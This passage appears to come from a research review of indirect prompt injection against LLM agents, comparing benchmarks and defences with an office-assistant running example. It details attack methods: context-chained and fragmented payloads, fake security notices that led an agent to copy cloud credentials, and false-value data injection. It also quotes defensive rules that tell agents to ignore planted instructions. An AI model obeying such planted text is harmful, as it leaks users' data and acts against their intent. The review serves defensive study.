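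| Parameter filling | "Enter the delivery date in the schedule" | The date |
| Conditional decision | "If the pumps will arrive after 1 June, cancel the order" | Whether the condition seems to be met |
| Functional calculation | "Order from the supplier with the lowest quote" | Which quote seems lowest |
| Authority grant | "Do what the README's setup section says" | The instructions that the assistant follows |

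The benchmark has 200 samples, with ten of each type in each of four simulated environments (banking, travel, an office workspace and Slack). The agent has 66 tools across the four environments, and the tool results that contain the payloads average about 280 tokens.

In the paper's example of a conditional decision, the user wants to transfer money only if the account balance is above $5,000. The tool result has a balance field of 100, but a description field contradicts it. An agent that relies on the description makes the transfer, which looks like what the user asked for. In another example, the agent has to find the client who made the largest payment and send that client a rebate. The payload contains a claim that the earlier records are corrupt and that someone else is the largest payer.

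Attacks like these are close to data injection. The README request exposes the assistant in a different way, because the user has asked it to follow outside instructions. A rule against following any instructions found in files would stop it from doing the task.

Suppose the setup section has four genuine steps, and a stranger gets a fifth step accepted that sends the project's contact list to an outside address. The user authorised the whole section, perhaps without reading it. The fifth step has the same position, grammar and apparent author as the others, so the assistant can only reject it by judging that sending out a contact list isn't part of setting up a project. Wang and colleagues say this attack goes beyond the implicit limits of what the user meant.

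Their own example of delegation is easier to defend against injection. The user asks the agent to read a cancellation code from a payment record and use it, and the record also contains a fake system error that recommends a transfer. The user has delegated only the choice of one value, so the agent could safely ignore the rest of the record. The tool-selection type is hardly context-dependent, since the user has already named the tool.

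AgentPI shows differences between types of context-dependent task. Some defences that restrict tool calls brought the ASR near zero for tool selection and delegation but did little for the other three types, where the agent calls a permitted tool for a bad reason. AgentPI does not show that context-dependent tasks are easier to attack than static ones, because it has no matching set of static tasks with the same payloads, and the attack changes along with the task type. The researchers also tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

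There is still good reason to expect the outcome to depend on the user's task. If the user only wants an email forwarded, any effect of its contents on the agent's actions is a sign that something has gone wrong. But if the user wants the date from the email, the contents have to affect the agent's actions, and the agent must work out which effects the user wanted. A tester could check this by putting the same payload in the email for both requests and comparing how the agent behaves.

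Wang and colleagues also say that none of the five earlier benchmarks they reviewed, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo, contains context-dependent tasks. This seems too strong, because they mention cases in their appendix where an AgentDojo user explicitly tells the agent to act on outside content. An overall AgentDojo score therefore averages over tasks that depend on context to different degrees.

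### How closely the payload matches the request

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of making an injection relevant to the user's task. Its main target was Agent-E, a web agent in which a planner writes a list of subtasks and a browser component carries them out. After each step, the planner checks progress and revises the list if necessary.

In plan injection, the attacker adds steps to the agent's stored plan and leaves the user's request and the web pages unchanged. This requires write access to wherever the plan is stored, for example through an unprotected file on the user's device, a cloud storage provider or a compromised browser extension. A stranger who can only email the office assistant has no such access, so this isn't indirect prompt injection in the usual sense. The study shows how readily a planner accepts a bad step already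 in its own plan, and the same words in an email would probably succeed less often. When the researchers added two defences to the prompts, injections in web content mostly failed, but a single plan injection still worked in up to 46% of cases on Agent-E.

The best-known figures come from a test on four kinds of case, with GPT-4o as the planner. Each kind had 15 samples, and the researchers ran each sample five times. These are the results for task-aligned injections, which relate the added step to the subject of the user's request:

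| Kind of case | What the attacker wants | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion question | The agent gives an opinion the attacker chose | 94.7% |
| Advertising | The agent recommends a product | 78.7% |
| Private data | The agent sends the user's details to an outside site | 35.6% |
| Factual question | The agent gives a false answer | 18.7% |

The attacker's goal changes from row to row along with the user's task, so the results don't show that opinion tasks are five times as vulnerable as factual ones. A false answer about which country has the most people conflicts with the pages the agent reads, but nothing the agent finds on the web can prove an opinion wrong. Injections unrelated to the request succeeded in 70.7% of opinion cases and in none of the factual ones, so much of the gap does not come from matching the injection to the request. Testing whether opinion tasks are more dangerous in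 general would require giving the agent the same harmful goal, such as sending out an address, during both kinds of task.

Comparisons within a row are better evidence because the task and the goal stay the same. Relating the injection to the request raised the ASR from 70.7% to 94.7% for opinions, from 0% to 18.7% for facts, and from 0% to 35.6% for private data. These figures are less precise than 75 independent runs would give, because five runs of the same sample tend to have similar results.

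For private data, the researchers also tried what they call context-chained injections, which add a step between the user's goal and the attacker's so that each step gives a reason for the next. If the user wants a recipe, for instance, the injection might suggest restaurants that serve the dish, ask for the user's address to find the nearest one, and then have the agent send that address to the attacker's site. Chaining raised the ASR from 35.6% to 53.3%.

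A second test used 45 web tasks from nine domains. Every injection tried to make the agent send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site, and an LLM wrote each one to fit what the agent had done so far. The result was clearest on Browser-use, an agent without a separate planner, where unrelated injections succeeded in 19% of cases, task-aligned ones in 31% and context-chained ones in 63%. On Agent-E, task-aligned injections succeeded in 20.6% of cases and context-chained ones in 46%.

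Since the goal was fixed, the differences must come from the injections, though perhaps not from their subject matter alone. A chained injection also contains more steps, and it gives a reason for the harmful step, which a related injection may not do. Patlan and colleagues argue that chained injections work because they are similar in meaning to both the user's task and the attacker's goal. They base this on a plot of only nine tasks, the first fifth of the set, and they did not vary similarity separately from the number of steps.

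*TopicAttack* (EMNLP 2025) uses a similar bridge in ordinary indirect injections. An LLM writes an invented conversation that gradually moves from the document's subject to the attacker's instruction. The conversation also adds length and may contain forged turns, and Chang and colleagues showed that each of these can affect the outcome by itself.

An attacker who wanted a contract from the office assistant might therefore write an email about the pumps. The email could say that the supplier confirms delivery dates only for customers with a signed contract on file, so that sending the contract looks like a step toward getting the date. This makes the payload more convincing for that request but useless for most others. A generic payload is less convincing but applies to every request. If a user makes predictable requests, such as a weekly check of delivery dates, the attacker can tailor the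 payload with little risk that it won't apply.

Vague requests may also help the attacker. Wang and colleagues point out that defences which compare an agent's actions with the user's intention have little to compare them with when the request is vague. The agent has the same problem. If the user asks it to "sort out the pump delivery", it could reasonably decide that sending a contract is part of the job, which would be harder to justify if the request were "enter the delivery date".

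### Whether the agent can do both jobs

An injection may ask the agent to do something in addition to the user's task or something that interferes with it. In *INFUSE*, the benchmark for terminal agents by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5's recorded steps suggest that it often treated injected instructions as prerequisites for the user's task, and then did both. An LLM judge found that injections had compromised 26.3% of its runs. Yet it finished the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs, about as often as without an attack (92.5%).

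GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of its 1,599 attacked runs, but that figure includes the many runs in which the attack failed. About 421 runs were compromised, and about 91 did not finish the user's task. Even if all 91 unfinished runs were compromised, at least about 330 of the 421 (78%) completed the user's task and also followed the injection. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed nothing wrong in those runs. The counts depend on a single LLM judge, which missed 24 of the 60 compromises that human reviewers found in a validation sample.

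In one run with such an injection, a user asked GPT-4o-mini to remove insecure cryptography from a Python project. The output of the agent's first command included a fake security notice requiring the agent to verify the project's cloud credentials before changing any cryptographic code. The agent repeated this requirement in its reasoning, read the credentials, copied them into a file tracked by the project, and then returned to the user's task.

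This is evidence that agents can do both the user's task and the injected one, but not that injections work better when both are possible. Testing that would have required a matched set of injections that interfere with the user's task. There seems to be no controlled test of this kind. Guo and colleagues moved a note between surfaces, but the note always contained a request for an extra task before the user's, so it offers no comparison either.

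The closest evidence comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026). The researchers asked five models to turn source material, such as inspection notes or supplier offers, into structured industrial documents, and tested five types of payload on every task. Payloads that told the model to replace a true value with a false one had the highest success rate in every task, at 74–97% of trials. Payloads that told it to override part of its instructions succeeded in 36–58%. The difference remained in the more resistant models. GPT-4o accepted every false value but obeyed only 30% of the overrides. A Claude Sonnet model, whose version the paper gives as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another, accepted 45% of the false values and obeyed none of the overrides.

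A false value is compatible with the user's task, since the model still produces the document in the required format. Watson and colleagues suggest that it looks like an ordinary correction, which users often ask for. But the payloads also differed in other ways. Some overrides told the model to insert a line announcing that the injection had succeeded, which probably looks at least as suspicious as a changed number. The model can also insert that line and still finish the document, so the overrides were not fully incompatible with the task.

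The results of Patlan and colleagues also show that compatibility alone isn't enough. An agent can recommend a product or send out the user's address in addition to running a search, but task-aligned injections got agents to recommend the product more than twice as often as to send the address. Harm and the number of actions needed probably matter too.

A tester could give the office assistant three requests that differ by one clause. In each case, the payload is an instruction to write a certain harmless word in the schedule's notes column.

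1. "Enter the delivery date in the schedule."
2. "Enter the delivery date in the schedule and leave the notes column empty."
3. "Enter the delivery date in the schedule and leave the price column empty."

The second request contains a restriction that the injected action would break, so the action conflicts with the user's task. The third contains a restriction that the action would not break. If the attack success rate (ASR) falls only for the second request, the conflict protects the assistant. If it falls equally for both, any restriction makes the assistant more careful.

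### Short and long tasks

A long task gives the agent more chances to read the payload and more decisions to make afterwards, but the harmless results that accumulate may keep it focused on the user's request.

Nguyen and colleagues compared each model's ASR with the average length of its runs on the same tasks without an attack. The correlation across models was about 0.50, so models with longer runs tended to be easier to compromise. When the researchers subtracted each model's average to compare only runs of the same model, the correlation across 21,532 attacked runs was about zero.

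An invented example shows how both can be true:

| | Average run | Compromised in its shorter runs | Compromised in its longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 steps | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 36 steps | 30% | 30% |

Model B has longer runs than Model A and is compromised more often, but neither model has a higher ASR in its longer runs, and giving Model A a longer job would not raise its ASR. Some other difference between the models must explain the gap. For example, Model B might open every file it finds, which would both lengthen its runs and expose it to more payloads.

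The correlation across models is also imprecise. It seems to be based on 15 models, and with that few, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8.

Length could still be harmful despite the zero result within models, because a model's longer runs were mostly on different tasks from its shorter ones, with different surfaces and different attacks. If long tasks gave the payload more chances to work but happened to have less convincing places for it, the two effects could cancel out. Nguyen and colleagues say their results do not establish a causal effect of longer tasks, and they did not test what happens when an agent has to finish in fewer steps.

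Run length can also distort the measured ASR. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR in the benchmark, at 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short. The researchers warn against interpreting the low rate as robustness, because an agent that stops early has less opportunity to reach the payload or act on it.

Tasks also differ in how much text they make the agent read, regardless of how many steps they take. The attack in *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) exploits long text and never states the malicious instruction in full. It splits the instruction into two fragments, such as what to send and to whom, and buries them in about 8,000 tokens of filler. A cue at the end tells the agent to find the fragments, combine them and act on the result. The attack is adaptive. After each failed attempt, one LLM scores how far the agent got on a scale from 1 to 9 and explains what went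 wrong, and another rewrites the fragments and the cue. The attacker therefore needs to run the target agent repeatedly and see its tool calls.

Across seven models and three services, this attack had an average ASR of 61.4%. A comparison attack that used the same kind of search but stated the instruction in full, without filler, reached 32.8%. The two attacks differ in both fragmentation and filler, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone. The fragmented attack could also succeed with the fragments in separate tool results, which suggests a risk for tasks that require combining information from several sources, such as "compare what the supplier's emails and the order page say about delivery". The paper did not compare such tasks with simpler ones.

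### Comparing domains

Several studies report results by domain or by task. These are the lowest and highest rates in each:

| Study | What it compares | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Three services, average of seven models | Slack, 55.0% | Email, 69.8% |
| Watson and colleagues | Six kinds of industrial document, average of five models | Customs classification, 59.0% | Product data and quality control, 70.4% |
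| Guo and colleagues | Three testbeds, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tool use, 19.3% | Coding, 67.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 40 terminal tasks, average of up to 19 models | Image processing, 4.6% | Technical writing, 51.6% |

The rates are not comparable between rows, because the attacks and models differ (and the Gemini figures are conditional ASRs).

In the first two studies, the domain made less difference than other factors. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GitHub came between email and Slack at 59.3%, and the three services spanned about 15 percentage points. The gap between the fragmented attack and the comparison attack was almost twice as large, at 29 points.

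Average attack success rates differ by 11 percentage points across the six industrial tasks, but range from 10.7% to 89.7% across the five models. Watson and colleagues conclude that the payload matters more than the task. In their results, no task was safest against every kind of payload, so a ranking of the tasks would depend on the attacker's goal. Predictive maintenance, in which the model writes work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, had the highest success rate of the six tasks for false values (97%) but the lowest for payloads that told the model to leave information out (27%). In quality control, these omission payloads succeeded 78% of the time. The researchers suggest that missing information is easier to notice in some documents than in others.

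This experiment is limited evidence about agents, however, because the models had no tools and only turned one document into another. In half of the trials, the payload was at the end of the prompt itself, where an outsider normally can't write. Payloads there succeeded in 73.2% of cases, compared with 57.0% for payloads hidden in the source document. The figures for each task average the two placements, so they probably overstate the success rate of an attacker who controls only the document.

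The terminal tasks vary far more, but domain labels explain only some of that variation. The six tasks labelled "Security" had rates from 8.5% to 49.1%, and one of them was among the three easiest tasks to attack, so security work did not make the models consistently more resistant to injection. A documentation task had a rate of 9.8% and a technical writing task 51.6%, although most people would put them in the same domain. The ten bug-fixing tasks were more alike, at 6.9–14.8%.

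Nguyen and colleagues examined five of the tasks with high rates. In all five, the agent had several surfaces to read, the payload fitted in plausibly, the user's prompt required the agent to read certain material, and the agent had to explore before acting. Only two of the five were long tasks. These features are consistent with the idea that an agent is most exposed when it has to learn what to do from its surroundings. But the researchers chose the five tasks because their rates were high and did not check whether tasks with low rates shared these features, so the features are only hypotheses about what raises the rates.

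Comparisons between domains are hard to interpret because a domain is a bundle of other things. If a tester moves the office assistant from email to coding, at least four of them change:

- The tools change, and with them what an attacker can achieve. An agent with a mail tool can leak a contract, and an agent with a command line can delete files.
- The surfaces change from email bodies and attachment names to READMEs, code and error messages.
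- The attacker's goals change, because a tester usually picks goals that make sense in the domain. Some of these are much more obviously harmful than others.
- The users' requests change. People ask coding agents to follow setup instructions more often than they ask email agents to obey a stranger.

The testbeds of Guo and colleagues differ in their surfaces, attacker goals and source of tasks, and any of these differences could explain why Gemini's rate was higher in coding than in tool use. This does not affect the researchers' own comparisons, which were between surfaces within a testbed.

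Even the terminal benchmark has the problem in a milder form. All its agents have the same single tool, a command line, but each attack runs only on tasks with a surface that can carry it. Two tasks with different rates may therefore have been tested with different attacks. They may also have been tested with different models, since the number of models per task ranges from 12 to 19. When the researchers repeated successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, which give the model more structured tools, only 22% succeeded again, so the rates for individual tasks could be quite different in another harness.

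AgentPI comes closer to separating domain from task, because it has the same five task types in all four of its environments. A tester could use it to see whether conditional decisions are riskier in banking than in travel. However, the published comparison is by attack type. Each combination also has ten samples, so only large differences would show.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) compared tasks within a single domain in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents During Task Execution*. They attacked a fictitious banking agent with injected instructions to send out personal data it had seen while working. The attacks succeeded most often during tasks that involved extracting data or authorising something, which have much the same structure as the attack. Since all the tasks were in banking, the domain cannot explain the difference. A close match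 between the task and the injected action might explain it, as it did for the web agents of Patlan and colleagues.

For the office assistant, this means "email" is too broad a category for judging risk. A request to send the supplier the company's account details already involves looking up private information and emailing it to an outsider, so an attacker would only have to change the recipient. A request to enter a delivery date uses the same inbox, but an attacker who wanted the account details would have to get the assistant to both look them up and email them.

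## Changing the format of what the model reads

All outside text passes through the harness before reaching the model, so the harness can change it. It can wrap a tool result in labels, reword it, or pass on only the values the task needs. Developers can also train a model to treat one part of its input purely as data. In tests with fixed payloads, some of these defences stop nearly all planted instructions. They do worse when the attacker adapts to them, and most do little against data injection, where the attacker's text passes for trusted data.

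### Delimiters, marks and encodings

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed three ways to show a model which text came from outside. In each case the harness changes the untrusted text and the system prompt explains the change. Applied to the supplier's email, they could look like this:

```
Original:    The pumps ship in May.
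Delimiting:  «The pumps ship in May.»
Marking:     The^pumps^ship^in^May.
Encoding:    VGhlIHB1bXBzIHNoaXAgaW4gTWF5Lg==
```

Delimiters show only where the outside text starts and stops. Marking puts a marker between every two words, so an attacker can't end the marked text by typing a closing character. Encoding rewrites the text, here in Base64, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols that doesn't look like sentences. But the model has to decode the text before using it, and a weaker model may make mistakes.

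On GPT models, spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2% with little effect on task performance. Microsoft has since added it to Prompt Shields, its product for blocking injections. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists spotlighting as one of several layers of defense.

Delimiting on its own has done much worse in later tests on agents. *RAISED* (2026) describes the version that comes with AgentDojo. The harness wraps every tool result in « and », and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between these marks. A related defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after every tool result. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, ran both against three stock attacks. These are the ASRs for the strongest attack, a note that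 claims to come from the user:

| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

Neither defence lowered utility much when there was no attack. Delimiters raised it by 8 percentage points on gpt-oss-120b and lowered it by 3 on Qwen3-32B. Repeating the request raised it by 7 points on gpt-oss-120b and lowered it by 6 on Qwen3-32B, but also lengthens the context with every tool call.

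An attacker can type the closing delimiter too. The harness can delete that character from incoming text or choose a random delimiter for each session, but models also accept approximate delimiters, so deleting the exact character may not be enough.

Marking may work for a different reason than the one its inventors gave. Google tested a version on its Gemini models, inserting a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the tokens help mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack, which makes the model less likely to act on them. If so, marking would do little against a false delivery date, which contains no such phrase.

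Tests with fixed attacks also make these defences look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), spotlighting and prompt sandwiching held AgentDojo's built-in attacks to an ASR as low as 1%, but both failed against a search that kept revising the payload. *CounterSteer* (2026) found that spotlighting with delimiters lowered the ASR on gpt-oss only from 85.0% to 69.4% in AgentDojo's banking tasks. In these tasks, users tell the agent to take payment details from a document, so the attacker can supply a false detail instead of an instruction.

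### Five defences on the same attacks

Nguyen and colleagues compared five defences in INFUSE, their benchmark for terminal agents, using 20 attacks and five small or mid-sized models.

| Defence | What happens to each tool result | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions | A reminder follows it, telling the agent to obey only the user's original task | 14.3% |
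| Typed delimiters | Labels around it name its source, such as file content | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | The agent's own model rewrites it as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | A classifier blocks it if it looks malicious | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | A classifier blocks it if it looks malicious | 44.0% |

(The figures for typed delimiters and paraphrasing are calculated from the published reductions of 32.5 and 16.3 points.)

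The researchers chose ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, because a defence can only show an effect where attacks succeed without it. Across the whole benchmark, the undefended ASR was 19.6%, so no defence could lower it by 43.9 points, as explicit instructions did on the ten tasks. The table is useful for comparing defences, but not for predicting how much each would help an ordinary agent.

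The comparison is slightly uneven because, for four of the five models, the researchers tested explicit instructions, typed delimiters and paraphrasing on only seven of the ten tasks. The three missing tasks had lower ASRs in the full benchmark (15–26%) than the other seven (30–52%), so these three defences probably look a little weaker than they would on all ten.

The instructions put the user's task in brackets at the start and tell the agent to follow only that task, not anything it finds in files or terminal output. The reminder after each tool result repeats this rule. In one run, a directory listing contained a fake notice that GPT-4o-mini had to add an administrator account before it could finish measuring disk usage. The agent ignored the notice and kept measuring.

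Explicit instructions raised utility by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. The gains probably occurred because an agent that ignores the injection has more steps left for the user's task. The rule will probably also interfere with requests that delegate a decision to outside text, such as a request to follow a README's setup section.

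Typed delimiters lowered the attack success rate on all five models, but reduced utility by 18.3 points for Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and colleagues describe this defence as purely structural, but their wrapper also ends with a sentence telling the agent not to follow instructions from untrusted data. The effect of the labels therefore can't be separated from the effect of that sentence in this experiment.

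Paraphrasing is the only one of the five that rewords what the agent reads. It raised the ASR by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 on Qwen2.5-14B. The rewriting model is prompted to remove commands but keep code, file paths, JSON and YAML unchanged, so a payload inside any of these can survive. The model also has to read the payload and may restate a false requirement as a neutral fact.

The two guard models are chat-safety classifiers, and INFUSE asked them whether each tool result contained an attempt to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour. They missed most of the successful attacks, perhaps because many INFUSE payloads look like ordinary project requirements.

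All 56 INFUSE payloads are fixed, and none was written to get past the reminder. *MINE* (2026) tested similar defences on Llama 3.1 70B with payloads that matched the topic of the surrounding document. Attacks still succeeded 61.1% of the time with a reminder and 80.1% of the time with a defensive instruction. These were question-answering tasks without tools, so the rates may not apply to agents, but they are a reason not to rely on the 14.3% figure.

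### Training a model to respect a data channel

A label helps only if the model takes notice of it, which training can make more likely. StruQ, an early method of this kind, reserves special tokens to separate data from instructions. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data section. The correct answer to the second kind ignores the extra instruction.
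2. In use, the harness puts outside text in the data section.
3. A filter deletes the reserved tokens from that text, so an attacker can't close the section by typing them.

Known handwritten attacks almost never succeeded against StruQ models. GCG, an automated search that uses the model's gradients to find a string that makes it follow the injected instruction, succeeded about 60% of the time.

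*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers instead. Suppose a user asks for a recipe, and the data says "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The good answer is an omelette recipe and the bad answer is about yoga. Training minimises this loss:

```
loss = -log σ( β × [ log( π(good|x) / π0(good|x) ) - log( π(bad|x) / π0(bad|x) ) ] )
```

Here *x* is the input with the injection, *π* is the probability under the model being trained, and *π0* is the probability under the model before training. The function *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, compared with the model before training.

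The attack success rates first reported for both methods were low, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that they came mainly from one injected prompt, an order to print a fixed phrase. The paper's own results with GCG differed considerably from those first reported.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found another problem when they applied SecAlign to agents. These are their results for Llama 3.3 70B:

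| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo ASR | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent ASR | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Utility on WASP, a set of web tasks | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| ASR under GCG, on general instructions | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

The SecAlign model's perfect security score on AgentDojo means little because the model completed only 6.2% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues traced the failure to the training examples, which had always put the injection at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction in the last message, which is the user's request when an agent starts work. A model trained this way returned an empty answer when asked to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment.

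Meta-SecAlign moves about half of the training injections to the beginning of the data and uses good and bad answers generated by the model itself before training, instead of by an older model. Training on GPT-5's answers, which were good but in a different style, gave an ASR of 28.5% on InjecAgent, compared with 0.5% for training on the model's own answers.

The rise in AgentDojo utility from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this Llama model. The undefended version often failed to produce a working tool call or repeated the same calls, and the training reduced both faults for reasons the researchers could not determine. Results for Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, are a better guide to how much utility a model usually loses from the training. Its AgentDojo ASR fell from 26.7% to 2.2% and its utility from 89.7% to 87.6%.

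Nguyen and colleagues tested the released Meta-SecAlign models on INFUSE, where the ASR also fell, from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8B model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70B model. These rates are well above those in the table, so the protection only partly carries over to terminal work.

Meta-SecAlign adds no overhead at run time, but it requires access to the model's weights. A company that runs its office assistant on a closed model has to rely on whatever similar training the vendor has done. The method also assumes that the harness puts every piece of text in the right channel and that the server prevents outside text from producing a real role marker. Chen and colleagues did not test injections that reinforce each other across several messages, and they say their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks such as GCG.

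### Passing on only the data the agent needs

Tool results usually contain much more than the agent needs, and the surplus gives attackers room for payloads. Yu and colleagues remove it with a method they call tool result parsing. The main part, ParseData, has four steps:

1. When the model decides to call a tool, it answers three questions. What data does it expect? What format must the data have? Are there logical limits on the values?
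2. The harness runs the tool but doesn't add the result to the agent context.
3. A separate prompt gives the model the result and its own list, and asks for only the values on the list. The prompt says to ignore any instructions in the result and to answer "None" for missing values.
4. The harness passes the extracted values to the agent and discards the rest.

Suppose the office assistant opens the supplier's order page, and a stranger has left a payload in the comments:

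```
Expected:     delivery_date: a date, YYYY-MM-DD, not in the past
Tool result:  Order 7731, 4 pumps. Delivery: 18 May 2027. Comments: PAYLOAD
Passed on:    delivery_date: 2027-05-18
```

If the payload is an order to email a contract to someone, it doesn't fit the output format because it isn't a date. The assistant receives the date and never reads the comment.

The check in this method is weaker than it looks because the model itself does it. In the third step, the model reads the whole result, including the payload, and could still write the attacker's text into the date field. For a field like this one, a few lines of ordinary code in the harness would be more reliable, since they could reject any value that is not a valid date in the expected range. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

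Extraction can lose information the agent needs. The supplier's email, for example, says that the pumps ship in May and that the order page gives the day. If the assistant requests only a delivery date, it gets "May" or "None" without the reference to the order page, because it had no indication that it would need that reference. This problem affects any task in which one document leads to the next.

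Some tasks need long passages, such as the full body of an email for a summary. For these, the researchers added a second module, CheckTool, which shows the text to the model and checks whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the harness either rejects the text or asks the model to delete the words that triggered the call. Otherwise, the text goes through.

The table shows utility without an attack and the ASR for the same strong attack as before:

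| Defence | gpt-oss-120b utility | gpt-oss-120b ASR | Llama 3.1 70B utility | Llama 3.1 70B ASR | Qwen3-32B utility | Qwen3-32B ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 26.5% | 49.5% | 22.2% | 83.5% | 29.8% |
| ParseData | 54.6% | 4.5% | 38.1% | 1.7% | 63.9% | 2.0% |
| CheckTool | 53.6% | 2.4% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 42.3% | 2.1% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.1% |

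Using both modules together stopped nearly every attack, but Qwen3-32B's utility fell by almost half. Under this attack, the model completed 47.4% of its tasks with both modules and 66.0% with no defence, so it is hard to accept Yu and colleagues' description of utility under attack as competitive for this model. ParseData alone seems the better choice, since it removed most of the successful attacks with a much smaller loss of utility. Giving the extraction step the whole conversation raised Qwen3-32B's utility from 63.9% to 72.2% but lowered Llama's from 38.1% to 25.8%, perhaps because the weaker model handled the extra text poorly.

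Extraction protects least when the required field is itself free text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to act on the supplier's unloading instructions:

```
Expected:     unloading_instructions: text
Tool result:  Unloading: Book a crane for 8 a.m. PAYLOAD
Passed on:    unloading_instructions: Book a crane for 8 a.m. PAYLOAD
```

An attacker might write that the site must first send a signed contract to a certain address. This payload is text and reads like an unloading instruction, so it meets every condition on the list. A length limit would leave less room, but the request for a contract fits in a short sentence.

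CheckTool would then have to tell the two instructions apart. It might catch the request for the contract, because that request makes the model call the mail tool. But the genuine instruction to book a crane could just as easily make the model call the calendar tool, and CheckTool would then delete it too. A false lifting weight would get through because it doesn't lead to a tool call. Yu and colleagues found that, on Qwen3-32B, CheckTool often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed information the task needed.

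A false value in the right format also gets through. If an attacker writes 20 June 2027 on the order page, the extraction step returns that date and the assistant enters it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a user who wants to pay a doctor. An injected sentence gives the attacker's address, in the right format, as the doctor's. Their tests covered only attacks that try to trigger an unauthorised action, so the near-zero success rates don't apply to false values.

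### Why separating out instructions does not stop data injection

Most of these defences separate the user's instructions from the tool results, but a single tool result can mix trusted and untrusted data. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign put an email's verified sender address and its body in the same data channel, and delimiters around the record enclose both. A model that never follows instructions from that channel can therefore still mistake a forged record for a real one. Choi and colleagues conclude that defences need to separate the trusted and untrusted parts of the agent's data.

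They tested two changes of format that aim to do this. Randomisation adds six random characters to every field name, so that "sender" might become "sender_q4m8zt", and tells the model to trust only fields with the right ending. On web pages, it replaces the predictable number of each element with a random identifier. Sanitisation strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from the untrusted fields. The table gives the range over six models:

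| Data and defence | Utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, no defence | 81.2–84.8% | 31.3–43.3% |
| JSON, randomisation | 74.1–83.9% | 0.0–3.0% |
| JSON, sanitisation | 67.9–72.3% | 0.0–3.0% |
| Web page, no defence | 97.8–100.0% | 33.3–100.0% |
| Web page, randomisation, identifier unknown to the attacker | 97.8–100.0% | 0.0% |
| Web page, randomisation, identifier known to the attacker | 97.8–100.0% | 60.0–100.0% |
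| Web page, sanitisation | 67.2–80.6% | 0.0–26.7% |

Sanitisation can do serious damage to outside text, which often contains these characters for legitimate reasons. Models accept so many imitations of a delimiter that the sanitiser has to remove a wide range of characters, and a web address or file path can become useless without its punctuation.

Randomisation works on web pages only as long as the identifier stays secret, but secrecy made no clear difference in JSON. The ASR stayed at 3.0% or below even when the attacker used the correct ending. Something else must have helped, perhaps the added instruction about which fields to trust, which the web version did not have. That instruction may have made the models more careful with all fields. Testing it without the random endings would help settle this.

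Choi and colleagues then ran several existing defences on their extended version of AgentDojo, with GPT-5.2 as the model. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under any of them. These are the results for data injection:

| Defence | How it works | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model has only its built-in training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
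| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomisation | Field names get random endings | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | A model without tools reads the outside data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | As above, with rules based on where each value came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Policies restrict tool calls | 22.2% |
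| CaMeL, strict | As in the normal version, but also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 data injections, which don't contain the wording it looks for. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through, since the agent appeared to be doing what the user had asked. It sent the other 14 to a human reviewer, but gave the right reason for only one.

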